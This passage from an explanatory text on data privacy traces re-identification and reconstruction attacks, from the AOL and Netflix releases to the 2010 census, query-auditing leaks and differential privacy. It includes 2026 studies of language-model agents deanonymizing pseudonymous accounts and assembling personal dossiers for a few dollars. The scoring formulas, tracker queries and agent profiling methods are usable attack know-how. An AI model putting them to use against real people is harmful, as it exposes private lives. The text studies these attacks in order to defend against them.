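| 130xx | Under 35 | Cancer |

The first hospital's table is k-anonymous with k = 4, and the second's with k = 6. An employer who sees only the first table would put the chance that Alice has AIDS at one in four, and one who sees only the second would put it at one in six. An employer who sees both can rule out every condition except AIDS, provided that both hospitals treated Alice for the same condition and recorded it in the same way.

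The other diagnoses in the example don't overlap, and they usually won't. Suppose there are 50 equally common diagnoses. The first table contains two false candidates, heart disease and viral infection. The chance that none of the other five patients in the second table has either is (48/50)^5, or 82%. Enlarging the second hospital's group from six patients to twenty lowers this to 46%, a modest improvement for such a loss of detail. Recording diagnoses more precisely raises the chance again.

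Ganta and colleagues traced the failure to two features that k-anonymity shares with several of its successors. An outsider can tell which group of records a person must belong to, and the table gives the exact diagnoses in that group. Each table therefore gives a short list of diagnoses that must include the person's own, and anyone with two tables can check which diagnoses appear on both lists. The value of k controls the length of each list but doesn't set a minimum number of diagnoses that two lists must share.

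### AOL: linkage within one person's searches

k-anonymity also requires the publisher to know which columns are quasi-identifiers. In August 2006 the internet company AOL published a file that had no such columns. It contained about 20 million searches that some 650,000 users had made over three months, and AOL meant it for researchers. The company had replaced each username with a number.

Two *New York Times* reporters, Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller, examined the searches of user 4417749, who had looked for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, several people with the surname Arnold, and homes sold in a particular subdivision of Gwinnett County. The reporters soon traced them to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that the searches were hers (*A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, 2006).

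The Weld attack had to match records across two files, but AOL had already done most of the matching by giving all of one person's searches the same number. Thousands of people might look for a landscaper in Lilburn, so nobody could have traced that query alone to Arnold. Her queries together narrowed down who she could be, and the number then linked her name to everything else she had typed, including searches about numb fingers and about a dog that urinated on everything. If AOL had left out the numbers, a few queries would still have identified someone, but most would not have. The file would also have been much less useful to researchers studying how people refine a search.

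Arnold told the reporters that she often looked up medical conditions for her friends. Her searches included a number of illnesses, so even a reader who had identified her correctly, as the reporters had, could easily have concluded wrongly that she was in poor health.

### Netflix: when any film can be a quasi-identifier

Two months after the AOL release, Netflix offered a prize of $1 million for a better way to recommend films. It published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, each consisting of a subscriber number, a film, one to five stars and a date. Netflix told contestants that they probably couldn't reliably identify even their own ratings, because it had released only a sample of its subscribers and had altered some of the data. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) tested this by asking acquaintances for their rating histories.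 They found two of the acquaintances in the file. Netflix had changed at most 1 of 306 ratings for one and 5 of 229 for the other.

Their attack begins with somebody who knows a few films that the target has watched, roughly what the target thought of them and roughly when. This could come from a chat at work. The attacker gives every record in the file a score, adding up the following for each known film that the record contains:

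weight × (e^(−difference in stars / 1.5) + e^(−difference in days / 30))

An exact match on stars and date gives 1 + 1 = 2, multiplied by the weight. If the attacker is off by one star and 14 days, the bracket comes to about 1.14. So a mistake lowers the right record's score without ruling it out. This is a large practical advance on the Weld attack, in which one wrong digit in a birth date would have prevented the match.

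The weight is 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated the film. A film with 100 ratings therefore counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. Weighting by likelihood ratios would make the difference even larger. Knowing that somebody rated the obscure film cuts 480,189 candidates to 100, which provides about 12 bits of information, while the popular film provides only about 2. However, the gentler weighting reduces the damage from one misremembered rare film.

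Some record always gets the highest score, even if the target is not in the file, and Netflix had released the records of only about one subscriber in eight. So the attacker measures how far the best score is ahead of the second best, and declares no match if the lead is less than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. To test this rule, Narayanan and Shmatikov ran the attack on a record, then deleted the record and ran it again. In most cases the attack found the record the first time and reported no match the second.

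An attacker needs very little knowledge to single out a subscriber's record. Eight films, even with two completely wrong and dates off by up to 14 days, were enough to single out 99% of records. Two films with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%. Without any dates, an attacker who knew six of eight films outside the 500 most rated could single out 84% of subscribers, and 90% of subscribers had rated at least five such films.

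A bigger file offers little extra protection, as a short calculation based loosely on a theorem in the paper shows. Suppose that every wrong record agrees with the target's on at most half of the target's films. The chance that a given wrong record agrees on m of those films, picked at random, is then at most (1/2)^m. With N records in the file, the chance that any wrong record agrees on all m is at most N × (1/2)^m. For Netflix's 480,189 records, 26 films bring this bound below 1%, and doubling the number of subscribers raises the requirement by only one film. Eight films or fewer were enough in practice because real records overlap by much less than half and the dates also help to tell them apart.

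k-anonymity has no good answer to data of this kind. The publisher can't know which films a colleague will mention over lunch, so every film is a potential quasi-identifier. For most subscribers, nobody else in the file had even a roughly similar list of films. To make each record agree with three others, Netflix would have had to blank out nearly everything that made the ratings worth publishing.

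To get the 99% figure, Narayanan and Shmatikov drew the attacker's eight films from the Netflix records themselves and then added errors. The figure measures how often a record can be singled out by someone who already has that knowledge. It does not measure how many subscribers an attacker could learn eight films about, or how many could be identified by name.

Narayanan and Shmatikov looked for names in the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people rate films publicly, often under their own names. The site's terms restricted automated collection, so they tried only a few dozen users, and the attack produced a candidate Netflix record for two of them. For nearly all the others, the best record was no more than 2 standard deviations ahead of the next, but for these two the lead was 28 and 15. Leads that large are hard to attribute to chance, but nobody confirmed the two matches, and they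 are the only evidence of actual identification. Narayanan and Shmatikov presented them as a proof of concept that did not measure how many IMDb users an attacker could find.

One of those two had rated films on Netflix that he had not rated in public. Narayanan and Shmatikov inferred his politics from his ratings of *Fahrenheit 9/11* and a documentary about Noam Chomsky, which seems reasonable. They also speculated half-jokingly about his weight because he disliked *Super Size Me*, which does not seem reasonable. They pointed out that such a link lasts. If he opens a new account somewhere under a false name and mentions a few of the same films, someone can use the old file to identify him again. Netflix cancelled a second contest in 2010 after subscribers sued and the Federal Trade Commission raised questions.

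### From columns to free text

The Netflix attack works on tables, but most of what people reveal about themselves online is in prose, such as a former employer mentioned in one comment and a child's school in another. A patient human reader can connect these details, but the formula above doesn't work on them because prose has no columns to compare. For years this gave pseudonymous writers a good deal of protection.

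Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) adapted the Netflix attack to free text in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. Language models first summarize what each person's posts reveal, such as jobs, places and interests. As in the original attack, the attacker then looks for the candidate who fits best and gives no answer unless the match is convincing. The main difference is that a model can read the most likely candidates' details closely and recognize when two vague remarks describe the same job.

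In the main test, the attack started from 987 people's LinkedIn profiles and had to find each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Lermen and colleagues measured precision, the share of proposed matches that are right, and recall, the share of people the attack correctly finds. At 99% precision, recall was 45.1%, against 0.1% for an adapted version of the Netflix method. That is about 445 correct matches with four or five mistakes, compared with one correct match. Most of the gain came from close reading, since ranking the summaries by similarity alone found only 4.4% of the people.

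The 0.1% comes from adapting the Netflix attack to career data, which the original attack did not use. Lermen and colleagues had to reduce each person to 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as programming languages and cities, before they could apply it. A fairer comparison used film discussions on Reddit, a large discussion site, where both methods worked from the same titles, ratings and dates. There the language models found 2.8% of users at 99% precision and the older method found none. Both results are far below the 99% of records that stood out in the Netflix file. The Netflix test gave the attacker eight films from the target's own record, whereas the Reddit users mentioned an average of only 2.5 films in both places. Among people who had mentioned ten or more, recall rose to 48.1%, although at a lower precision of 90%.

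Abandoning an account and starting another does not seem to protect users much. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories in two, removed a year of comments in between, and tried to match the earlier half to the later. They still linked a third of users at 99% precision. Recall falls slowly as the number of candidates grows. In the Hacker News test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% among 1,000 candidates to 55% among 89,000, and the team extrapolated that it would be 27% among 100 million.

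All these tests needed people whose identity the researchers already knew, and such people are easier to identify than average. The Hacker News users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages before the researchers removed the links, so they had never tried hard to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues concede that their recall may therefore be too high. But they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar in real attacks, because a careful attacker has no reason to guess more rashly when a target is harder to identify.

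Even if that is right, precision would fall in a search that included people with no account in the pool. Each of the 987 people had one. If only one in ten of the people an attacker looks for had an account there, and the attack made wrong guesses at the same rate per person searched, precision would fall from 99% to about 91%. If only one in a hundred had an account, it would fall to about 50%, meaning that about half of the attack's matches would be wrong. An attacker who searches a whole population will therefore misidentify many people unless they set a much stricter threshold for a match.

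In a separate experiment, AI agents searched the open web instead of a fixed pool. They correctly identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users and named the wrong person for 25, for $1 to $4 per profile. Here too, the researchers had taken known people and removed the direct identifiers. The closest they came to testing really anonymous people was with interviews of scientists, which the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agents appear to have identified nine of the 33 scientists who talked about their past research. The researchers judged these matches by hand and could not fully verify them.

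The experiments used language models from around the end of 2025, and models have improved quickly since. Claude Fable 5.2 could name many of Desai and colleagues' anonymous reviewers without searching.

### What happens when an investigation costs $16

Lermen and colleagues note that their models exploit clues that a skilled investigator would also recognise. The models make such investigations cheaper. The lower price matters because hardly anyone used to be important enough to investigate, which gave most people roughly the protection that American courts call practical obscurity.

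In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that starts from a named person and writes a dossier using sources anyone can query. It answered intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' family, relationships and whereabouts as well as professional investigators did, at one eighteenth of the cost.

According to a Russian news report, *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), three investigators and the agent tackled 88 questions about seven volunteers. The investigators charged $72 an hour on average, answered 55% correctly and cost $284 per investigation. The agent reached the same score for $16, and 78% when it could spend about $70. It also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators got right.

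In a larger part of the study, the agent wrote full dossiers on about 140 volunteers for around $100 each, according to Antipov, and 89 of the volunteers reviewed the results. They rated the accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average. Paleka and colleagues report that the median volunteer thought a human would have needed 30 hours to produce the same dossier.

Some of the findings are compositional leaks in the strict sense. One volunteer's dossier dated a current relationship from about 2017 and an earlier one from 2017 to 2019. Neither set of dates is embarrassing by itself, but the volunteer confirmed that the overlap exposed an affair they had thought well hidden. Another dossier connected a volunteer to their father, although the volunteer said that "neither of us ever wrote this publicly".

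The expense of searching protects secrets that emerge only from combined facts more than it protects secrets stated on a single page. A searcher who wants to know whether someone had an affair may not know which facts would show it. A thousand scattered facts about a person make 499,500 pairs, and almost all of them reveal nothing. No investigator paid by the hour would check them all, but an AI agent is cheap enough to check many more of them.

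The factor of eighteen may not hold more widely, since it comes from a small sample of seven volunteers and three investigators. According to Antipov, the investigators could not interview witnesses or visit places, which is a large part of what clients hire them to do. People who volunteer to have a dossier written about them may also have less to hide than others, or may be easier to find online.

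The dossiers also contained mistakes. Antipov reports that almost 97% of the volunteers found at least one, and that a detailed check of 20 dossiers put the share of false statements at about 3%. At that rate, a dossier with 300 statements would have about nine false ones, written as confidently as the rest. In one dossier, the agent mistook the family cat, which had a Facebook page, for the volunteer's sister. A false claim about a criminal record would be more serious, and a reader who pays $16 for a dossier may not spend another $284 to check it.

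A more basic objection is that the time and money needed to link records never protected the people in most danger. A stalker or a vengeful former partner will spend 30 hours on it without pay. Data brokers already sold cheap profiles of millions of people, and face-search services matched strangers' photographs. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge these services but reply that such work has typically needed specialised data and tools, or a lot of human labour.

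Both points seem right, but they concern different threats. For someone determined to investigate one person, the agent saves time and perhaps finds a little more. For an organisation that wants to know about everybody, cost was the main obstacle. Investigating 100,000 people would cost about $28 million at $284 each, but $1.6 million at $16 each. An employer could look into every applicant, or a government into everyone who attended a protest. An attacker could also combine the methods from the two studies, first putting a name to an anonymous account for a few dollars and then ordering a dossier on that name. Paleka and colleagues conclude that without legal limits AI gives governments and others unprecedented power over speech and privacy. Their experiment did not test such use, but it shows that the price would no longer prevent it.

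Clearview, which sells face recognition to police forces, has been testing a tool that starts from a face match and looks for the person's possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social accounts, as Lacsina reported in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*.

An attacker with access to someone's phone doesn't need to match records, because all the data on it already belongs to one person. AOL's user number tied Thelma Arnold's searches together in much the same way. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, built a system that imitates how an advertising company might use a language model to profile people from the data their apps collect, and 465 participants ran it on their own phones. It drew invasive conclusions about them from only part of their data, though some were wrong, according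 to Bot Mutiny's *Harvard Study Reveals AI Smartphone Privacy Leakage* (2026). Taking part significantly affected participants' willingness to give apps access to such data in future.

Someone who lets an app see their photos may not think about what a model could infer from them. Radway and colleagues therefore want phone makers to change how they ask for consent, so that users learn what an app could do with their data before they grant access.

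## Reconstructing data from many answers, and why refusals also leak

The attacks on Weld, the AOL users and the Netflix subscribers all started from a file of individual records. Even when an organisation keeps such a file private and releases only totals and averages, someone who collects enough of these figures can often work out the individual records. Researchers call this a reconstruction attack.

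The simplest way to reconstruct data is subtraction. If ten employees earn $640,000 between them, and nine of the ten earn $575,000, the tenth earns $65,000. Neither total alone reveals anyone's pay. Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, traced the problem to the "small vestiges" of the original data that even innocuous statistics contain.

### Padding out a small group

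A database can refuse questions about small groups. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, and its pay database gives totals only for groups of at least ten. It must also refuse groups of more than 90, because subtracting such a group's total from the whole payroll would give the total for the few people left out. These rules still allow a total for 30 people and a total for 29 of the same people. Anyone who can describe both groups can subtract one total from the other to find the remaining person's pay.

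Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979) that a questioner can almost always find one. A tracker is an ordinary condition that the questioner uses as padding. Say the firm has one female lawyer, and 40 of its employees work in London. The questioner asks for the total pay of four groups:

- everyone in London
- everyone outside London
- everyone who is in London or is a female lawyer
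- everyone who is outside London or is a female lawyer

Every group has between 40 and 61 members, so the database answers all four questions. The London and non-London totals add up to the firm's whole payroll. The other two totals add up to the payroll plus the lawyer's salary, because she is in both groups and everyone else is in only one. Subtracting the first sum from the second gives her salary.

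The same padding works for any other small group in the firm. With a minimum group size of ten, any condition that fits between 20 and 80 employees works. A minimum above 25 would defeat this kind of tracker, but the database could then answer questions only about groups of roughly a quarter to three quarters of the firm. The rule fails because the database applies it to each question separately, and every question in the attack passes.

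### How wrong the answers have to be

Another defence is to add a small error to every answer. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved how large the errors must be to protect the data. Their attack looks for a database that fits all the answers, allowing for the errors.

For example, suppose that of four employees, Ana and Ben have complained to a regulator, and Cho and Dev have not. Who complained is secret, but a questioner can ask how many people in a group have complained, and knows that each answer may be off by one.

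| Group | True count | Answer | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cho | 2 | 3 | At least two complained |
| Ben, Cho, Dev | 1 | 0 | At most one complained |
| Ana, Cho, Dev | 1 | 0 | At most one complained |

If Ana had not complained, the first answer would mean that Ben and Cho both had, but the second answer rules that out. So Ana complained. The third answer then implies that Cho and Dev did not, and the first implies that Ben did. Only one of the 16 possible databases fits, although all three answers were wrong.

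These errors happened to be revealing. If all three had been right, 11 of the 16 databases would still have fit the answers, because the questioner would have known only that each answer might be off by one. With more people and more questions, the attack depends much less on luck.

In Dinur and Nissim's theorem, a database has n records, each containing one secret bit (a 0 or a 1). A questioner can choose any group of records and ask how many 1s it contains, and the database may give any answer within E of the true count. If E grows more slowly than √n as n increases, a questioner who asks about n(log n)² random groups can recover all but a vanishingly small share of the bits, with near certainty and a feasible amount of computing. Preventing this requires errors of at least the order of √n.

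The square root appears because mistakes in a wrong database partly cancel. Suppose there are 10,000 records, so √n is 100, and a candidate database is wrong about 1,000 of them. A random group contains about 500 of these mistakes. Some turn a 0 into a 1 and others turn a 1 into a 0, so the candidate's count for the group may be off by only about 16. If the real answers are never off by more than 5, a candidate is ruled out when its count is off by more than 10, which happens on about half of all random questions. There are at most 2^10,000 candidates, and each question removes about half of the remaining bad ones, so a little over 10,000 questions should remove them all.

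Nobody could check 2^10,000 candidates one by one, so Dinur and Nissim let each bit take any value from 0 to 1. This turns the search into a linear program, a kind of problem that a computer can solve quickly. They then rounded each value in the solution to 0 or 1.

A questioner with unlimited time could overcome much larger errors. If someone asks how many people in every possible group are marked 1, and each answer is off by at most E, any database that fits the answers to within E is wrong about at most 4E people. The people it wrongly marks 0 form one of these groups. The database's count for that group is zero, and the true count is the size of the group. Both counts are within E of the answer, so the group has at most 2E members. The same limit applies to the people it wrongly marks 1. With 10,000 records and errors of up to 100, the questioner would be wrong about at most 400 people,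 but would need 2^10,000 questions.

The theorem describes how the required error grows with the number of records, so it does not imply that for 10,000 records an error of 90 is unsafe and one of 110 is safe. Errors of order √n are also necessary but not always sufficient, because more questions can require more noise. Dwork and Nissim's *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* drew attention to the case where there are far fewer questions than records and much less noise is enough. The same noise affects small counts more than large ones. An error of 100 barely changes a count of 5,000 but makes a count of 20 useless.

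### The 2010 census

Dinur and Nissim's questioner can choose the groups, while a statistical agency decides which tables to publish. The agency may still publish so many that this control gives little protection. For the 2010 census, the US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics, almost 500 for every resident. Most of the tables covered single census blocks, the smallest areas on its maps. Before making the tables, the Bureau had swapped some households' records between places, and it relied on combining the remaining records into totals to hide them.

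Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), most of them current or former Bureau staff, tested that protection in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. Their simplest example is a block in Yankton, South Dakota, with one resident. One table shows that the resident is white, another that he is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he is not Hispanic, so a reader has to combine the tables to get the whole description.

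Reconstructing larger blocks requires a computer. Every published count is a sum over the unknown records, so the tables form a set of equations. The team used commercial software to find records that satisfy them. They used 34 of the 180 sets of tables and recovered each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. In one block in Jefferson County, Alabama, only one set of 16 records fits the tables, and it includes one man in his late sixties, who is white. Anyone who knows his age and address can therefore learn the race recorded for him, even though most of the block's residents are Black.

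*A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022) objected to earlier results, arguing that finding one reconstruction that fits the tables proves little because a practically infinite number do. Abowd and colleagues responded by computing how different any two solutions for a block could be. With ages grouped into 38 bands, 70% of inhabited blocks had only one solution. An attacker can make this check with public data alone, and so know that the reconstruction of those blocks is exactly right. These blocks are mostly small, so they contain only 31% of the population, or 97 million people. Muralidhar's objection holds only partly for the other blocks, since a reconstruction of the whole country could be wrong about at most 20.1% of records.

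The check also shows how much extra tables matter. With 32 sets of tables, the team could be certain about the records of only 83 million people. Adding two more sets, both about race, made the team certain about another 14 million.

The attacker recovers the swapped file, not people's actual responses, but the Bureau had swapped so little that this made only a modest difference. Of the reconstructed records, 91.9% matched a real response on all five characteristics when ages were grouped into bands, and 46.6% did when ages had to match exactly.

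To put names to the records, the team linked them to commercial files from around 2010 that listed names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. This attached a race and ethnicity to 166 million people, 68 million of them correctly, a precision of 41%. Many of the commercial addresses and ages disagreed with the census. To simulate a very well-informed attacker, the team also used names, blocks, sexes and ages from the census itself. This attached a race and ethnicity to 268 million people, 208 million of them correctly, a precision of 78%.

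### Would guessing have done as well?

The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected in 2022 that someone could do nearly as well by guessing from population patterns. Most Americans live near people of the same race, so an attacker can ignore the reconstruction and assume that everyone in a block gave its most common answer. The objection is right for the national figures. With the commercial files, such guesses were correct 46% of the time, compared with 41% for the reconstruction.

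In the Bureau's reply, Abowd and colleagues count an inference as a breach only if it depends on the person's own response, the same test as in differential privacy. For example, 96.7% of residents of Lincoln County, West Virginia, identify as white. Guessing that a particular resident is white is not a breach under this test, because the guess would usually be right even if she had never filled in a census form.

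So they looked at people for whom guessing should fail. Each of these people differs in race or ethnicity from most of their block, is the only person there of their sex and age band, and lives in a block with only one solution. The table gives the precision of each method for the well-informed attacker.

| Method | Everyone | People who differ from most of their block |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 77.9% | 95.2% |
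| Guess the block's most common answer | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Guess in proportion to the block's mix | 66.3% | 20.2% |

The right-hand group contained 3.4 million people. The attack produced an answer for 2.4 million of them, and 2.3 million of those answers were correct.

The 95% overstates what a real attacker could have done in 2010. Abowd and colleagues used the confidential responses to identify people who differed from their neighbours. An outsider would have to choose people who look unusual in the reconstruction, some of whom would look unusual only because of swapping. The commercial files gave almost the same figure, but only after the team excluded everyone whom those files placed in the wrong block, and an attacker would not know whom to exclude.

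Even so, the reply answers the objection. Ruggles and Van Riper's guesser does well on average because it is right about people who resemble their neighbours, but it is wrong about nearly everyone else, and those are the people a census most needs to protect. Race is also a fairly mild example, because neighbours often know it already. Abowd and colleagues point out that other census tables could reveal whether a couple is in a same-sex marriage, whether a child is adopted or whether a household has more people than its lease allows. They did not reconstruct those tables, so we don't know how well the attack would work on them.

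The team also tried stronger defences on the 2010 data. When they swapped half of all households, the well-informed attacker was still correct for 78% of the people who stood out. The Bureau's system for the 2020 census, which adds noise calibrated to guarantee differential privacy, reduced this to 22%, about the same as guessing in proportion.

### The Bureau can no longer add noise

The Census Bureau can no longer use that system for new statistics. On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) barred the Bureau from adding random noise to any statistical product. The order's preferred method is coarsening, which means publishing less detail, for example through rounding or wider age ranges. It allows suppression, or leaving figures out, as a last resort. The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains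 that the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, so the Bureau cannot return to its 2010 method. Figures from the 2020 census stay as they are.

The Bureau cited concerns that noise had made its statistics less accurate and less trusted. America First Legal, a law group co-founded by President Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, had already sued over the 2020 system last year, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). A court dismissed the case in early 2026, and the plaintiffs dropped that complaint when they refiled (Beecher Local, *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues*, 2026).

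The change will take several years. The Bureau plans to publish trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to finish converting the American Community Survey, its large yearly survey, by 2029. The order delayed the survey's one-year estimates, which the Census Bureau (2026) released on October 29. They cover only places with at least 20,000 people. The Census Bureau (2026) said in December that the five-year estimates, which cover much smaller areas, are due in January 2027. Hart (2026) reported in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that Bureau leaders said in August they were not discontinuing any products.

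Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, wrote that the order moves the Bureau back towards the standards of the 1980 census. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, argued that coarsening can fail even when it removes a lot of detail. Dwork helped to invent differential privacy, so this is not a neutral view, but the example can be checked by hand. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To hide each firm's size, the Bureau publishes only combined totals. With invented numbers, they might be:

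| Published total | Employees |
|---|---|
| Both firms in North Bend | 17 |
| Both firms in South Bend | 28 |
| Both breweries | 32 |
| Both bottling companies | 13 |

These four totals don't determine any firm's size. If every firm has at least one employee, the North Bend brewery could have from 5 to 16. But the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottling company are the two publicly owned firms. If the Bureau also publishes their combined total of 20, the brewery's size is (17 − 13 + 20) / 2 = 12, and the other three sizes follow by subtraction.

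Coarsening can still work if the Bureau removes enough detail. For example, it could stop publishing detailed tables for single blocks, which would leave the 2010 attack with far fewer equations to use. But states use block data to draw voting districts, and small communities would lose statistics that nobody else collects. If the Bureau instead kept the detail of 2010 and dropped the swapping, a reconstruction would reveal people's real answers.

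### When the refusal is the answer

Suppression means deciding in advance which figures to withhold. A database that answers questions one at a time can instead refuse only those whose answers, combined with earlier ones, would reveal someone's data. If it has already given the total pay of ten employees, it refuses to give the total for nine of them, since the difference is the tenth employee's pay. Computer scientists call this query auditing. It seems to fix the weakness of a minimum group size, because the auditor takes all the earlier answers into account.

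Suppose the database has revealed that the largest of three salaries, a, b and c, is 9. Someone now asks for the largest of a and b. If the true answer is 9, giving it exposes nobody, because the questioner can't tell whether a or b is the 9. If the true answer is lower, giving it would show that c is 9. An auditor that refuses only when an answer would expose someone therefore refuses only when c is 9, so a questioner who knows the rule learns c from the refusal.

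The damage can be worse when people can ask for both totals and maxima. Say the three salaries add up to 15, and someone asks for the largest. If it is 5, all three must be 5. If it is higher, the answer doesn't reveal any one person's salary. The auditor refuses only when the largest is 5, so its refusal reveals all three salaries. An AI agent that declines only risky questions can leak data in the same way.

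In 2005 Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim proposed a solution called simulatable auditing, in which the auditor decides whether to refuse without looking at the real data. It uses only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, all of which the questioner already has. It considers every set of salaries that fits the earlier answers, works out what the new answer would be for each, and refuses if any of those answers would expose someone. The questioner could run the same check, so a refusal gives them no new information.

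In the example, the largest of a and b might be below 9, and answering would then expose c. The auditor therefore refuses whatever the salaries are, so the questioner can no longer conclude from a refusal that c is 9.

The drawback is that the auditor refuses many harmless questions. If each of the three employees is equally likely to be the best paid, the true answer would be harmless two times in three. In a firm of 100 employees where everyone knows the top salary, answering a question about the highest salary among 99 of them would be harmless 99 times in 100, but the auditor must refuse it every time.

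Totals are easier to protect. Whether a set of totals isolates one person's salary depends only on which people are in each group, not on what they earn. An auditor can check this without looking at the salaries, so its refusals reveal nothing about them. Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing*, found that such an auditor needs to refuse few questions when the database is large. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes a later method that handles mixtures of totals, maxima and minima, also without leaking information through refusals.

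These auditors prevent only exact disclosure, so their answers can still narrow a salary to a small range. If nobody at a firm earns more than $100,000, and a and b together earn $190,000, each earns at least $90,000. The auditor would allow that total because it does not reveal either exact salary. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim also proposed a stricter test, under which the auditor refuses if an answer could change the questioner's odds on someone's salary too much. This requires the auditor to assume what the questioner believed beforehand.

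That assumption can easily be wrong. The auditor has a record of what it has told the questioner, but not of what the questioner has learned elsewhere. If b asks for the total pay of a and b, b can subtract their own salary and get a's. Two colleagues can also split the work, with one asking for the total of ten salaries and the other for the total of nine of those ten. The auditor can prevent this by treating all questioners as one person, but then a trivial question from one of them can permanently block an important question from another.

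## Differential privacy and the composition theorems

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006 as a property of the procedure that produces an output. A publisher can check that property without knowing who will read the output or what else they have read, whereas an auditor that limits how much each answer can change a questioner's odds has to guess what the questioner already believes. Differential privacy also has composition theorems, which bound how much many outputs reveal together. The example of Alice's two hospitals shows that k-anonymity cannot have such a theorem.

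### The definition

The procedure must be partly random, so that the same data can lead to different outputs. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's data. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan (2010), in *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, call a procedure M ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

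Under ε-differential privacy, changing one person's data, or replacing it with meaningless values, can make any output more or less likely by a factor of at most e^ε. That factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and 2.7 when ε is 1, but when ε is 10 it is about 22,000, which is hardly a limit.

This factor is the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. Suppose an observer knows every record in a health insurer's database except Alice's, and wants to know whether she has claimed for depression. The two possibilities correspond to two datasets that differ only in her record. Whatever the insurer publishes can therefore multiply or divide the observer's odds by at most e^ε. An observer who starts at 50% can get to 52.5% if ε is 0.1, and to 73% if ε is 1.

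The bound does not depend on auxiliary information. It holds for every possible pair of datasets, whatever the other records contain and however many of them the observer has seen. An observer with a voter roll and information from a coworker may start from different odds, but the output can still change those odds by at most the same factor.

No exact answer satisfies the definition. If 417 people have claimed for depression, an exact procedure outputs 417 with probability 1. With one claimant fewer, that probability falls to 0, and no finite e^ε allows such a change. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) points out that this rules out looking at raw data directly. For the same reason, an AI assistant that always reports a restaurant charge correctly has no finite ε.

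### Two ways to add randomness

Randomised response is older than differential privacy. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. Suppose a firm asks 1,000 employees whether they are looking for another job. Each employee tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, they tell the truth. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer yes for heads and no for tails.

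A job-hunter then says yes with probability 3/4 and anyone else with probability 1/4. A job-hunter is three times as likely to say yes, so ε is ln 3, about 1.1. The firm can still estimate the number of job-hunters. With none, it would expect 250 yeses, and each job-hunter adds half a yes on average, so 300 yeses suggest about 100 job-hunters. The coin tosses make this estimate uncertain by about 27 either way.

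Employees who answer like this don't have to trust the firm, because it never receives their true answers. If a trusted party already holds the true answers, it can publish a much more accurate total with the same ε. *Why Privacy Needs Composition* (Steinke and Ullman, 2020) gives the example of an insurer that tells an employer how many of its staff have claimed for a certain condition. Yesterday the answer was 416. Today, after one new employee has joined, it is 417. The employer learns little from either number alone, but with both it can tell that the new employee has the condition.

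The insurer can prevent this by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, in which the probability of an error v is proportional to e^(−ε|v|). Suppose it publishes 420 today. The error is 4 if the true count is 416 and 3 if it is 417. The probabilities of these errors are proportional to e^(−4ε) and e^(−3ε), so 420 is e^ε times as likely to be published if the true count is 417 as if it is 416. Similarly, 415 is e^ε times as likely if the true count is 416 as if it is 417. No published figure is more than e^ε times as likely under one of these counts as under the other. With ε at 0.1, half of all published counts are within 7 of the truth.

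The noise a statistic needs is proportional to how much one person can change it. One person changes a count by at most 1, but can change a payroll total by up to $100,000 if salaries at the firm go that high. With ε at 0.1, that payroll total has a typical error of $1 million.

### Why the epsilons add

If the insurer adds fresh noise to the count each day, the employer can ask every day for thirty days and average the answers, which cancels much of the noise.

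Basic composition bounds how much this can reveal, and the proof is short. Let the first output be y₁ and the second y₂. The probability of seeing both is the probability of y₁ multiplied by the probability of y₂ given y₁. The likelihood ratio for the pair is therefore a product:

Pr[y₁ | D] / Pr[y₁ | D′] × Pr[y₂ | D, y₁] / Pr[y₂ | D′, y₁] ≤ e^(ε₁) × e^(ε₂) = e^(ε₁ + ε₂)

Each further output multiplies the ratio by at most its own e^ε, so the epsilons add.

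Thirty daily counts, each with an ε of 0.1, therefore have a total ε of 3 and can multiply the employer's odds by at most e^3, or about 20. A single output multiplied the odds by that much in the example of the job-hunting employee, and ninety counts could multiply them by as much as all three outputs did together. Evidence still accumulates under differential privacy, but no faster than a known rate.

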